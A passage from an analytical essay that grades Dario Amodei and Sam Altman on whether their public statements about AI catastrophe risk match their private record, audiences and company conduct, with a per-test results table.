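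More of OpenAI's private record is public than Anthropic's, largely because of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He had published his warning about machine intelligence three months earlier, and he evidently didn't dismiss in private the danger he had described in public. The email can also support a less flattering reading, since he moves quickly in it from a grave danger to a reason for starting a laboratory.

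These emails show what Altman thought before OpenAI existed. Critics care about 2024, when his essays stopped mentioning extinction, and the emails don't show whether he had a private estimate of the risk then.

When OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, they said he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said on a podcast that he had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. OpenAI reinstated him within days, and a law firm that reviewed the dismissal concluded that concerns about product safety had not caused it. Toner was defending her own decision, and even if she is right, misdescribing safety processes to a board is different from hiding how likely he thinks a catastrophe is.

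### Results by test

These grades depend heavily on a few documents, so the rows are far from independent. Anthropic's video for investors counts against it on four of the seven tests, and two essays by Altman account for most of the problems found on the tests for matched questions and change over time. The number of failures in each column therefore means little. Nobody has coded either man's statements blind, and a proper count could change several of the results.

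| Test | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Equal standard | **Mixed.** Amodei gives odds for catastrophe and doesn't plead ignorance, but in November 2026 he broke his own rules about promoting benefits. | **Not testable.** Altman has given no general reason for leaving out the odds, so there is no rule to apply to his other forecasts. |
| Matched questions | **Mixed.** He gave odds for both outcomes in 2025. In the video for investors, the cures had a deadline and the danger had no number. | **Failed.** Altman's essays since 2024 date the advances and say little about how likely disaster is. He treated the two alike in January 2023. |
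| Audience | **Mixed.** He raises danger with every audience, but made his boldest promise of cures in a video to sell shares. Samin's claim about private meetings is unconfirmed. | **Mixed.** Altman was vaguer with senators than in the statement he signed two weeks later, though he asked them for regulation. |
| Change over time | **Mixed.** His estimate of the danger has stayed fairly steady since 2023. His forecast of cures became bolder before the sale, without new results to justify it. | **Mixed.** Talk of extinction faded as the company grew and its models improved. Altman backed pacing in 2026, when there was fresh evidence of danger. |
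| Private record | **Not testable.** Almost no internal documents are public. Hubinger's estimate is consistent with Amodei's. | **Mixed.** Altman's emails from 2015 match his public warnings. Nothing public shows what he privately estimated after 2023, and a former director disputes his candor. |
| Conduct | **Mixed.** Anthropic accepts outside evaluators and has promised to take as long as safety requires, but critics say it has weakened such promises before. | **Failed.** OpenAI disbanded the team to which it had promised 20% of its computing power, reportedly without ever providing it. |
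| Reversed interest | **Passed.** Amodei admitted weeks before the expected listing that AI companies hadn't delivered, and on listing day that trials take time. The video is the exception. | **Not testable.** In Altman's case, it is unclear which answer would have served the company. Simo's caution about cures is a point in OpenAI's favor. |
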